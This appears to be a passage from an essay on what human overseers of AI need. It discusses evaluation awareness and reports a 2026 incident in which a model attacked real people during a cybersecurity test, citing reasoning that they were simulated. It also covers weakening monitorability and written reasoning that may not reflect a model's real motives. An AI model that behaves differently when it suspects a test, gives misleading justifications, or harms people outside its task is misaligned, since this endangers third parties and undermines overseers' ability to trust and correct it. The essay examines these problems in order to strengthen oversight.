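A model that suspects it is being tested may also change its behaviour. It might behave better than it would in use, which would make the test results too favourable, or it might decide that nothing it does is real and behave worse. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no indication of which happened or by how much. The report does show that, judging by signals inside the model, awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice it made in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5.

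An incident in July 2026 shows why the second possibility matters. During a cybersecurity test run by AISI, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

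They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was fake. This seems right, because the behaviour shows what the model is capable of, and a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are imaginary is dangerous if it is often wrong about that. Good behaviour should be treated differently, because it may show only how the model acts when it suspects that someone is looking.

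Watching a system in use avoids part of this problem, and developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. An overseer may read in a model's reasoning that it believed its targets were simulated, but this written explanation may not reflect why the model acted.

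### What the four positions would have the overseer do

People who want to extend literacy to AI can point to Feinstein's competent outsider. An overseer who can't follow a proof can leave OpenAI's announcement, find Xena's post and learn that some of the Lean code doesn't cover the main theorem. This takes about ten minutes and no mathematics. It works because an expert has examined the code and written about it publicly, which nobody has done for the recruiter's screening system.

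Human-factors researchers would teach the overseer to evaluate the checks made on the work. For a proof, this means being able to read the formal statement, and for a translated program, knowing what the tests cover and where the two languages differ. The overseer doesn't need much of the knowledge required to write the proof or the program, but the knowledge they do need is highly specialised. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* observes that Sumner's translation guide makes sense to a Rust expert. A general course would not have prepared anyone to correct the guide.

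Those who put responsibility on institutions would ask who supplies the means of checking. Xena's author could test a proof only on a computer that Anthropic lent, and cheema can't work out the effect of test awareness because Anthropic hasn't published the figures. An overseer with excellent judgement would still need the computer and the figures.

Scholars who treat literacy as a social practice and a form of critique would look at how mathematicians and programmers decide together which checks to trust, partly through public arguments like Kelley's. They may worry about what happens when AI produces results faster than these communities can discuss them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in formal proof support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

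These scholars' habit of critique is most useful on test awareness, because critical readers ask under what conditions someone produced a text, and for whom. A historian reading a soldier's cheerful letter home asks whether the soldier expected a censor to open it. An overseer reading a transcript of an AI system behaving well can similarly ask whether anything in the situation suggested a test, and whether the system has ever had the same opportunity when nothing did. Few AI literacy courses teach this, although media teachers have asked such questions about newspapers for decades. Asking these questions won't show the overseer how differently the system behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but it gives them a reason not to accept a clean test report until somebody has tried to measure the difference.
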